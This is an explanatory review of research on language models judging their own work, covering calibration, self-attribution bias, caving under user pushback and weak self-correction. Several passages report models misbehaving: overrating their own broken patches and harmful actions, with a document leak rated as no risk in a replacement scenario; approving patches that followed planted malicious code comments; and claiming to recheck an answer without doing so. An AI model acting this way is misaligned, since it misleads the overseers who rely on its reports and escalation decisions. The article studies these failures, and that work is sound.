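# How reliably language models judge their own work and decide when to ask a human

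## What it means for a model to judge its own work

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Developers now use these models to check work as well as do it, for instance by judging whether an answer is right or whether a person should review a decision first. A model makes a self-judgment when it assesses its own work. The reliability of self-judgments matters most when nobody else checks the work, because the model's assessment then determines what happens next.

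In an example from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an engineer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run commands) to fix an error in a login service, and the agent writes a patch that doesn't work. The engineer then asks a second agent, running on the same model, whether the patch works. This agent calls it a correct and complete fix and gives it a 92% chance of success. Another agent, instructed to look for bugs, still gives it an 85% chance.

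Suppose the agent must also either merge the patch into the product or call a person. Its self-judgment now has three separate outputs. The verdict is that the patch is correct, the confidence is 92%, and the decision is either to act by merging the patch or to escalate, which means handing the matter to a human instead.

Some products separate a model's verdict on a piece of work from the decision to accept it, although a confident verdict can seem to settle that decision. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a reviewing agent that includes in every review an assessment of whether the pull request (a proposed change to code) is ready to approve. That assessment does not count toward the approvals the change needs. An administrator has to switch on approvals that do count, and can limit them to certain files.

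Meta's code review system, RADAR, produces a verdict, a confidence score and a decision about whether to send a change to a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model sorts what a change contains into safe categories, such as formatting or the removal of dead code, and risk signals, such as a logic error or a security hole. The model also rates its confidence out of ten. RADAR accepts a change automatically only if everything in it counts as safe and the confidence is at least 8. A change that the model finds safe with a confidence of 7 therefore goes to a person, even though it has the same verdict as one accepted at 8. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them.

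DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent calls a tool or commits a change, it implicitly chooses to go ahead without asking for guidance. How confident it should be before going ahead depends on how harmful a mistake would be compared with how much of a person's time asking would take.

### One text, two speakers

A language model receives a chatbot conversation as one continuous text, though the user sees separate turns. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of model software, describes how a program converts the conversation. The program joins the messages, each labeled with its speaker, into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Special markers show where each turn by the user or the assistant (the model) begins. The program ends the sequence with a marker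 that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same conversion and calls the result "a single flat token sequence". The model's context is all the text it has before it when it writes its next words.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface programs use to reach its model, Claude, is stateless, so the caller sends the full conversation with every request and nothing else carries over. (A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side for a few minutes so that the caller doesn't have to resend it.) A developer can write the earlier assistant turns instead of using Claude's own, or begin an answer for Claude to complete. In one of the guide's examples,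 a user asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, the assistant's turn already contains "The answer is (", and Claude adds "C".

A model's own work is therefore just text in its context, and the model has no separate memory of writing it. When a user asks whether a patch is right, the model reads the patch in a position that marks it as the assistant's. It no longer has any reasons for the patch that the text leaves out. This makes it rather puzzling that a model would favor its own work, since it has no memory of effort to protect. It also narrows the possible causes to the text's position, a statement about who wrote it, or the wording itself, which may resemble what the model would write anyway.

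### Actor and judge

A call is one run of a model on one context. The actor is the call that produces an output or action, and the judge is the call that assesses it. The two can be more or less separate, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) compares several arrangements. The model may write a patch and rate it in the same response, so that one call is both actor and judge. The patch may instead be in an earlier assistant turn, after which the user asks for a rating. Or it may be in a user message that starts a new conversation. The engineer's reviewing agent was set up in this last way, as a separate call to the same model as the actor.

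A model judges on-policy when it judges text it generated, and off-policy when it judges text from another source, even if the conversation presents that text as the model's own. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Because developers can write the assistant's turns, an experimenter can put a patch by Claude into the earlier turns of a GPT model and ask GPT to rate "its" work. GPT is then judging off-policy, whether or not it treats the patch as its own.

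Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, then use it to judge its own output. Khullar and colleagues warn that a judge can look better in such a test than it is in use.

Models already commonly judge their own work, at least in code review. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. AI companies use the practice too. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews each change in a fresh context before the author submits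 it. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, so the process also routes work to humans.

Models also approve tool use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that decides, in place of a person, whether a coding agent may take an action outside its usual limits. The reviewing agent reads a compact transcript without the coding agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier with a similar job. Researchers also use models to score benchmark answers that would take people too long to read, and developers use such scores as a training signal. In several of these systems, the judge may be a different model from the actor, or a small classifier, in which case the term "self-judgment" fits only loosely.

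### Measuring a judge

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. If a judge is well calibrated, nine in ten of the patches it rates at 90% will work. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the judge's *n* assessments into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

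$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of assessments in bin *m*. Say a judge assesses 100 patches. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90%, and 30 of those work. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 20 of those work. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.4 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. A perfectly calibrated judge has an ECE of 0.

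The absolute value in the formula stops overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another, which can happen in a plain average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from how often GPT-5-mini escalated that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, very near the true 78%. But this average combined errors that offset each other. Within particular groups of cases, the estimate was up to 38 points too low (on loan applications) and up to 27 points too high (on toxic comments).

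Discrimination, a different property, is how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three working patches score 90, 80 and 60, and two broken ones score 70 and 50. The working patch scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a working and a broken patch, all except 60 against 70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works as well for ratings out of ten as for probabilities.

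A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a judge answers "80%" for each of 100 patches, of which 80 work. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores don't show which patches to check. An engineer with time to check 20 patches would have to choose at random and would find about four of the 20 broken ones. Suppose another judge gives every working patch 99% and every broken one 95%. It badly overstates the chance that the broken patches work, but an engineer who checked the 20 lowest-scored patches would find all the broken ones.

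Kaddour and colleagues found something close to the first judge in practice. They had GPT-5.2-Codex review patches by the same model for 100 programming tasks, and its estimates had an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling, which passes all the scores through a single fitted curve, reduced the ECE to 0.01. It could not improve the AUROC of 0.58, because a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order. The corrected estimates were about right on average but still gave little help in choosing what to check. Escalation needs discrimination to send the right cases to a person, and it needs calibration so that the threshold in a rule such as "escalate below 75%" matches the actual success rate.

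### Lenient to everything, or lenient to itself

Suppose a model gives one of its own broken patches 8 out of 10. The score is too high, but we can't tell from it whether the model overrates all work or only its own. The remedy depends on which it is. Rescaling the scores may correct a model that overrates everything, while moving the patch into a new conversation would not help. If the model overrates only what appears in its own turns, the new conversation may be enough to fix the problem.

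One way to test whether a model favours its own work is to have it judge other models' work too, as Kaddour and colleagues did with patches from different model families. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its own patches' chances of success 23 percentage points higher than those of the others, but Gemini 3 Pro favoured GPT's patches over its own by 19 points. Every judge was overconfident about every model's patches, so models' leniency towards their own work cannot be the main source of the overconfidence in that experiment. GPT's 23-point gap is harder to interpret because the patches also differed in quality. In the main experiment, GPT solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 22%, so GPT's patches may have deserved part of the higher estimate.

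If a model gives the same patch, word for word, an 8 when it appears in the model's own turn and a 4 when it appears in a user's message, the patch's quality cannot explain the gap. Khullar and colleagues, who call such a shift self-attribution bias, make this comparison and then repeat it with patches that other models wrote. The repetition checks whether one question format simply produces higher scores than the other. If it does, scores should rise for all the patches, so a rise confined to the model's own patches points to authorship.

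The harm from leniency also depends on which scores it raises. Adding ten points to all five of the patch scores above changes calibration but not the order, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. If only the two broken patches gain fifteen points, they score 85 and 65, and the working patch scores higher in only three of the six pairs. The AUROC then drops to 0.5, so the judge tells good patches from bad no better than chance.

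## Why a model stays with its first answer

When a user asks a model to think again about a question, the model's context includes its first reply. Having that reply in context greatly changes the model's confidence, even when the reply contains only an answer with no working. It should make no difference in that case, because the model produced the answer from the same question and the same training, so the answer adds no new information.

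### Showing and hiding the answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing its first answer affects a model's final answer. They asked models two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, then asked for a final answer in a second message. They left the first answer in the conversation in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

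The second message also included advice, supposedly from another language model. The researchers invented this adviser so that they could choose its answer and accuracy. Its advice either supported or opposed the first answer. In a third condition, "xx" hid the adviser's answer too, so the model received no advice. The message gave the adviser's accuracy as anywhere from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100%. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions.

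The table gives the share of first answers that Gemma changed.

| First answer | Agreeing advice | No advice | Opposing advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0% | 0% | 39.2% | 13.1% |
| Hidden | near 0% | about 12% | 85.0% | 32.5% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its row, since each kind of advice had the same number of trials.)

The right baseline is the condition in which the model can't see its first answer and gets no advice. A model picks its words partly at random and reacts to small changes in wording, so it sometimes gives a different answer when asked twice. Nothing else can cause a change in the baseline, where Gemma changed about one answer in eight. When Gemma could see its first answer, again without advice, it changed none. Without the baseline, a reader might think Gemma changed none simply because it knew the answers.

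Gemma's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the two options after rescaling them for calibration, also changed. In the baseline, its final confidence was on average within a tenth of a percentage point of where it should have been. When its earlier answer was visible, its confidence was 21 points too high. This is choice-supportive bias, in which seeing one's earlier choice increases confidence in it.

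A model may keep its first answer because it just copies whatever answer appears in its turn. To test this, the researchers had Gemma pick the even number out of two, which it always did correctly, and then replaced its answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, but changed its own right answer in only 8.8%, so it was evidently reading the question again. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of the trials, though in some of these the adviser also backed the wrong answer.

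The bias toward a visible first answer persisted even when the relevant facts were also in the context. The researchers tested this because the bias might arise from text in the context outweighing knowledge stored in the model. They invented cities and listed 400 latitudes in the context. Gemma changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones.

The bias disappeared when the message attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a drive to be consistent with itself. That may be right, but the message also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could have led Gemma to give the answer less weight regardless of which model wrote it.

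Three other models showed the bias. Showing the model its first answer cut the share of changed answers by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and by 15.3 in GPT-4o. With no advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. In o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers), the rate fell from 42.6% when the answer was hidden to 18.1% when it was visible. A small DeepSeek chat model changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with the answer than after advice that opposed it. The model evidently couldn't use the advice, so the researchers didn't analyze it further.

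### Opposing advice counts for too much

The same experiment uncovered an error in the opposite direction. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a model should have after hearing advice. Suppose it has confidence *p* in option b, and an adviser with accuracy *q* picks option a. Its confidence in b should become

$$P(b \mid \text{adviser picks } a) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule puts its new confidence at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The model should be 17 points less confident but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires. A fall of that size would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. If the adviser agreed instead, the model's confidence should rise to 90%. Gemma's response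 to agreement was nearly correct, with rises 1.1 times as large as they should have been.

The formula also implies that a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily. When the adviser was right 60% of the time, Gemma was more likely than not to switch unless its confidence exceeded 92%. The threshold was 96% for an adviser who was right 70% of the time, and 77% even for one at 50%, whose advice carries no information.

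When the first answer is visible, giving it too much weight raises the model's confidence in it, while giving too much weight to an objection lowers that confidence. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B was 9 points too confident in its first answer, and GPT-4o was 25 points not confident enough. Gemma 3 27B made both errors too, but they cancelled out, leaving its confidence within one point of the ideal on average.

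### When a user pushes back

Users often ask a model "Are you sure?" but rarely quote an adviser's accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), better known as the FlipFlop experiment, tested this and similar challenges on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Accuracy fell by about 8 points after "Are you sure?" and by about 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

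Every model lost accuracy, even though each was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones, and because changing a wrong answer doesn't always correct it.

Lee (2026) sets out this trade-off in *Room to Reconsider*. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

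$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

Pushback helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *a* is the share of questions the model first answers correctly, *c* is the rate at which it corrects wrong answers, and *k* is the rate at which it abandons right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so pushback helps only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

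More recent models don't do this reliably. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer in two ways. It counted how many right answers each model lost and how many wrong ones the model corrected.

| Model | Right at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (−72, +6) | 114 (−30, +11) |
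| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (−9, +10) | 49 (−93, +11) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (−2, +7) | 166 (−14, +11) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (−6, +12) | 77 (−14, +18) |

Neither challenge contains evidence about the answer, and the researchers used both on right and wrong answers. GPT-5.2 changed half of its right answers after the milder challenge, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood that one but changed most of its right answers after the blunter one. Gemini 3 Pro rarely changed its answers, so giving way isn't inevitable. *Who Flips?* (2026) also found that the model matters most. Seven models differed by up to 80 percentage points in how often counterarguments changed their answers, but lengthening the arguments changed that rate by at most 10.5 points for any model.

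A model may claim to have checked its answer when it has only given in to pushback. In one case from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to decide whether a number would be smaller or larger than 93.5 after 54 rounds of a short program. Haiku correctly answered "smaller", though it calculated the number as 93 and the true value was 87. It kept this answer when the next message only asked for a final decision. When the message opened with a fairly confident statement that the answer was wrong, Haiku said it would recalculate more carefully, but it showed no calculation and changed its answer to "larger".

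Some of the damage comes from limiting the model to a short reply. Lee told four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before their final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones. It was right on 66% of the questions at first, so the formula gives a gain of 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). Even with the longer limit, it abandoned 11% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence.

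Another of Lee's models, OLMo 2 7B, never changed an answer when it had to reply without any reasoning. In the city latitude experiment, the Gemma models and GPT-4o also answered in a fixed format without reasoning, which may partly explain why they tended to keep their first answers. The format can't be the whole explanation, since o1-preview could reason and showed the bias too.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) suggests that room to reply doesn't help every small model either. Under pushback, a Qwen model abandoned 42% of its right answers and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong ones. For a Llama model, the figures were 43% and 14%.

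Models therefore tend to confirm an answer when nobody challenges it and to back down when somebody does, and neither response depends enough on whether the answer is right.

### Asking a model to find its own mistakes

Asking for a review in neutral terms may not avoid both errors. In the early 2020s several groups reported that models could improve their reasoning this way, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) disputed it in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, criticize the answer, and then answer again with the criticism in view. All four models they tested lost accuracy on school mathematics problems and on a test of common sense. GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on the test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

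The earlier gains had depended on an answer key. Researchers had used it to stop the process as soon as the model reached the right answer, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, even random changes would raise accuracy. When Huang and colleagues applied the rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, it fell from 75.9% to 75.1%. They argue that models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct, so asking for criticism may simply push them towards a different answer.

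"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also found a flaw in a study of sentence writing. The study's request for a revision spelled out requirements that its original request had left vague. When the original request included those requirements, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Checking inside a chain of reasoning

These models predate reasoning models such as o1-preview. A reasoning model often reaches an answer partway through its working, then continues with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". This looks like self-correction, and many researchers thought it was why reasoning models do so well.

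Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what the extra working achieves in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model read each chain line by line and marked every line that offered an answer to the problem. When people checked 426 of these marks, they agreed with 94%. The researchers counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, and sorted the reflections by what happened to the answer:

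- A right answer stayed right.
- A wrong answer stayed the same.
- A wrong answer gave way to a different wrong answer.
- A wrong answer became right.
- A right answer became wrong.

The first two types, which confirm an answer, made up more than 90% of all reflections. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

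However, a model should confirm an answer that is right. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest of the eight models, got 89% of its first candidate answers right, so even a perfect checker would have confirmed most of them. The counting method also inflates the share of confirmations. A model that states a right answer seven times adds six confirming reflections, while a corrected mistake may add only one. The models restated their answers most often on the easier problems.

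A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that ended up right. Kang and colleagues give the accuracy of each model's first and final answers, from which we can calculate this share, net of right answers that became wrong. Qwen3-8B improved from 81.2% to 84.7%, a gain of 3.5 points out of a possible 18.8, or 19%. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-0528 was 14%, and the lowest among the eight models was 7%. Reflection thus helped somewhat, but it corrected a net total of less than a fifth of the wrong first answers.

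Training on examples of successful correction didn't make models better at correcting their own answers. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models on sets of worked solutions, varying the share that contained a corrected mistake from none to all. With every mix, the models replaced a wrong candidate answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. Training on solutions with more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The researchers suggest this may be because long solutions show a model several ways to approach a problem.

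In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the checks that two reasoning models make after settling on an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could expose a mistake.

They then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut off the reasoning after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This fixed 43 of the 62, so the models evidently could solve many of these problems. But the experiment has the same weakness as the early studies with answer keys. The researchers used the prompt only where they knew the answer was wrong, so the results don't show how many right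 answers it would change to wrong ones.

A model may repeat a mistake even after being told that its answer was wrong. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. They told each model which of its questions had failed and had it explain why before trying again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts broke the same kind of rule as the first. The rate expected by chance was 75%, given how common each kind of failure was, so the excess is real but modest. Simply telling the model to try again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection, which suggests that much of the gain came from having a second attempt. The reasoning models improved no more than the others.

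### Where newer models do correct themselves

Results from 2026 are more encouraging for tasks where a model can easily check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be hard to find, but a model can check them simply by going through the formula. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, which have no such check. The table shows what happened to three of the models' answers, as a percentage of all questions.

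| Task and model | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 6.4 |
| Formulas: DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.2 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Formulas: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.3 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Expert exam: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 78.0 |
| Expert exam: DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 71.5 |
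| Expert exam: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8.0 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 68.0 |

Haiku fixed about three quarters of its wrong answers on the formulas and kept all of its right ones. On the exam, it fixed an eighth of its wrong answers and abandoned three quarters of its right ones. Its exam accuracy still rose from 11% to 13.5%, but only because it had so few right answers to lose. Many of those right answers were probably guesses.

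Gemini 3 Pro got 97% of the formulas right on its first attempt and then corrected the rest. This is strong evidence that a current model can revise selectively when it can test the answer, but weaker evidence that seeing its first attempt helps, because Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a fresh attempt at the same question.

A model asked to revise can also change its answer just because it was asked. In a word game where players give one-word clues and no clue is simply correct, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

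The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the newer MiniMax-M2 and found that it monitored its own work more effectively than DeepSeek-R1. But *FoE* (2026) reports that reasoning models get worse at correcting errors as they go on to second and later solutions. In these later solutions, models refuse to correct an error, or only appear to correct it, more often than they fix it.

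Choosing when a model reviews its answer may help. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy from making a model reconsider only when its next-word probabilities indicate uncertainty. This method can't catch mistakes the model makes confidently.

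## How judgment changes when an action appears as the model's own

An experimenter can hide a model's first answer before asking the question again, but a model judging a patch has to read the patch. A developer can still choose where in the conversation the patch appears. Two groups of experiments test how much that choice matters by moving identical text between the model's own turn and a user's message. In some experiments the model rates an action, and in others it has a chance to correct an error.

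### Rating the same action in different places

Khullar and colleagues had models rate actions in three formats. In the same-turn format, a model writes a patch and then rates "your patch" in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch is already in an assistant turn and the user asks for a rating of "the above patch". In the baseline format, the patch is in a user message that opens a new conversation. The scoring instructions are the same in all three formats, so a more favorable rating when the patch is in an assistant turn than at baseline is a sign of self-attribution bias.

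The researchers used four main collections of actions. For code correctness, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. For code risk, the researchers planted comments in the code, made to look as if they came from its maintainers, that asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, then asked the models how risky each patch was or whether to approve it. For computer use, they assembled 200 scenarios with actions that did not come from the models. Half of the scenarios involved phishing or scam emails. In the last collection, an assistant facing replacement handles a company's email and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The ten models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August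 2025.

SWE-bench comes with tests that show which patches work, so we can check the correctness ratings. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means GPT-5 would rate a broken patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs at baseline and 11 of 100 in the same-turn format. The AUROC fell mainly because GPT-5 rated broken patches higher when they appeared as its own work. Its ratings of working patches rose less, so the two groups became harder to tell apart.

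A baseline of 0.99 is unusually high. GPT-5.2-Codex, a newer model, scored only 0.58 when Kaddour and colleagues had it review its own patches. The broken patches in the SWE-bench experiment were probably easy to recognize, so the drop to 0.89 may not carry over to harder cases, where judges are less accurate to begin with.

The bias also changed decisions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction when the patch appeared as its own. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline but 0 when the leak appeared in its own turn. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. But the computer-use analysis excludes cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. A model that rejects an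 action in this way may well be judging it harshly, so excluding these cases could make the bias look larger.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier (2025) version of this work, found the effect even for an action the model hadn't chosen. After the experimenters forced models to click on a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

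Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of code. They found no consistent change in the bias, though it weakened in some cases with longer reasoning. They suggest it weakened because the hidden reasoning isn't kept in the conversation, so the text the model later rates is no longer quite what it produced.

### Telling the model who wrote the patch

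Telling a model that it wrote a patch affects its judgment less than putting the patch in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues took insecure patches in the baseline format and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average risk rating usually stayed within half a point out of ten across these versions. Its ratings fell much further when the patch was in its own turn and it had in fact written it.

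This result concerns whether a label can create the bias, and a label might still remove it. The researchers varied the label only when the patch was in a user's message. In the experiment on city latitudes, the bias toward a visible first answer disappeared when the message attributed that answer to another model. The patch ratings therefore don't show that models ignore statements about authorship.

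The bias was also strongest on-policy, when the judge had written the patch itself. Khullar and colleagues had each model rate patches from every model, and most of the largest rises above the baseline ratings came when a model rated its own patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Sonnet's own turns. GPT-5 is a different judge, but its baseline AUROC was also 0.99, so it could tell these patches apart too.

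Testing a judge on a fixed set of examples can therefore make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a team wants its coding agent to merge any patch that it rates 8 or higher. The team puts patches by people and other models into the agent's turns, finds that almost no broken patch scores 8 or higher, and adopts the rule. In use, the agent rates its own patches. If it rates the broken ones two points too high, a patch that deserves a 6 gets merged. The team's test couldn't have revealed this, because the agent mostly doesn't inflate its ratings of other authors' patches. Teams may still be tempted to ask for the rating in the same conversation, because a follow-up question is simple to add and can reuse computation that the model has already done.

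The difference between on-policy and off-policy judging isn't absolute, though. Ratings shifted noticeably in the 200 computer-use scenarios, even though no model had generated those actions. On essays about ethical dilemmas, which the judge also hadn't written, three of the ten models became more lenient on average when the essay appeared as their own, and the other seven became harsher. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

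A model may also detect that it didn't write the inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that recent models can sometimes detect when an experimenter has written their earlier turns. Some also claim successful coding runs as their own more readily than failed ones. An experimenter who puts a broken patch in a model's turn therefore can't be sure that the model treats it as its own work.

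Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. They didn't study long sessions with many turns, or what happens when a program shortens a conversation to save space. They also had few cases in which a model did something seriously harmful without being pushed. In the same-turn format, they used patches from calls that hadn't also asked for a rating, so the bias they measured may be smaller than it would be in real use.

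### A test in which authorship made no difference

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for a similar bias in how models respond to corrections. They had four mid-tier models write texts under rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. For each of 85 drafts that broke a rule, they found an edit that, according to the program, fixed the problem without breaking another rule. They then asked the model that wrote the draft, still in its original conversation, whether to accept the edit. They asked the same of a model from a different family, which saw the draft in a new conversation.

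Models rejected 15.3% of edits to their own work, while other models rejected 20.4%. If models defended their own work, they should have rejected more edits than the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 percentage points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the work to 2.7 points more, so the data are consistent with no effect. In a smaller pilot, telling a model that it had written the draft made no difference.

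This is weaker evidence against self-attribution bias than it may seem, because the two judges were different models. Author models from all four families rejected about 15% of the edits, while the models they were compared with rejected between 9% and 44%. Differences in strictness between the models could therefore hide an author's leniency toward its own work. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by having the same model judge in both positions. The tasks also differ, since a model can easily check whether an edit puts a sentence in capitals, but rating a whole patch leaves more room for leniency.

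### Correcting the same error in different places

A model that judges its own work leniently might also leave its own errors in place. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; since revised) tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own turn. In one condition, Tsui inserts an error into the assistant's turn and lets the model continue from there. In the other, the user's message contains the same error, and the model replies. One example asks for 1 + 1 and inserts the answer 3. The model stopped without correcting the 3 when it was in its own turn, but replied that the sum was 2 when the user gave the same answer.

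Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. For example, if a model does so 28.4% of the time when the error is in its own turn and 80% when it is in the user's, the blind spot is 1 − 0.284/0.80, or 64.5%. That is also the average Tsui reports for 14 open models that don't use reasoning. A blind spot of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and a negative value means the model corrects errors in its own turn more often than errors in the user's.

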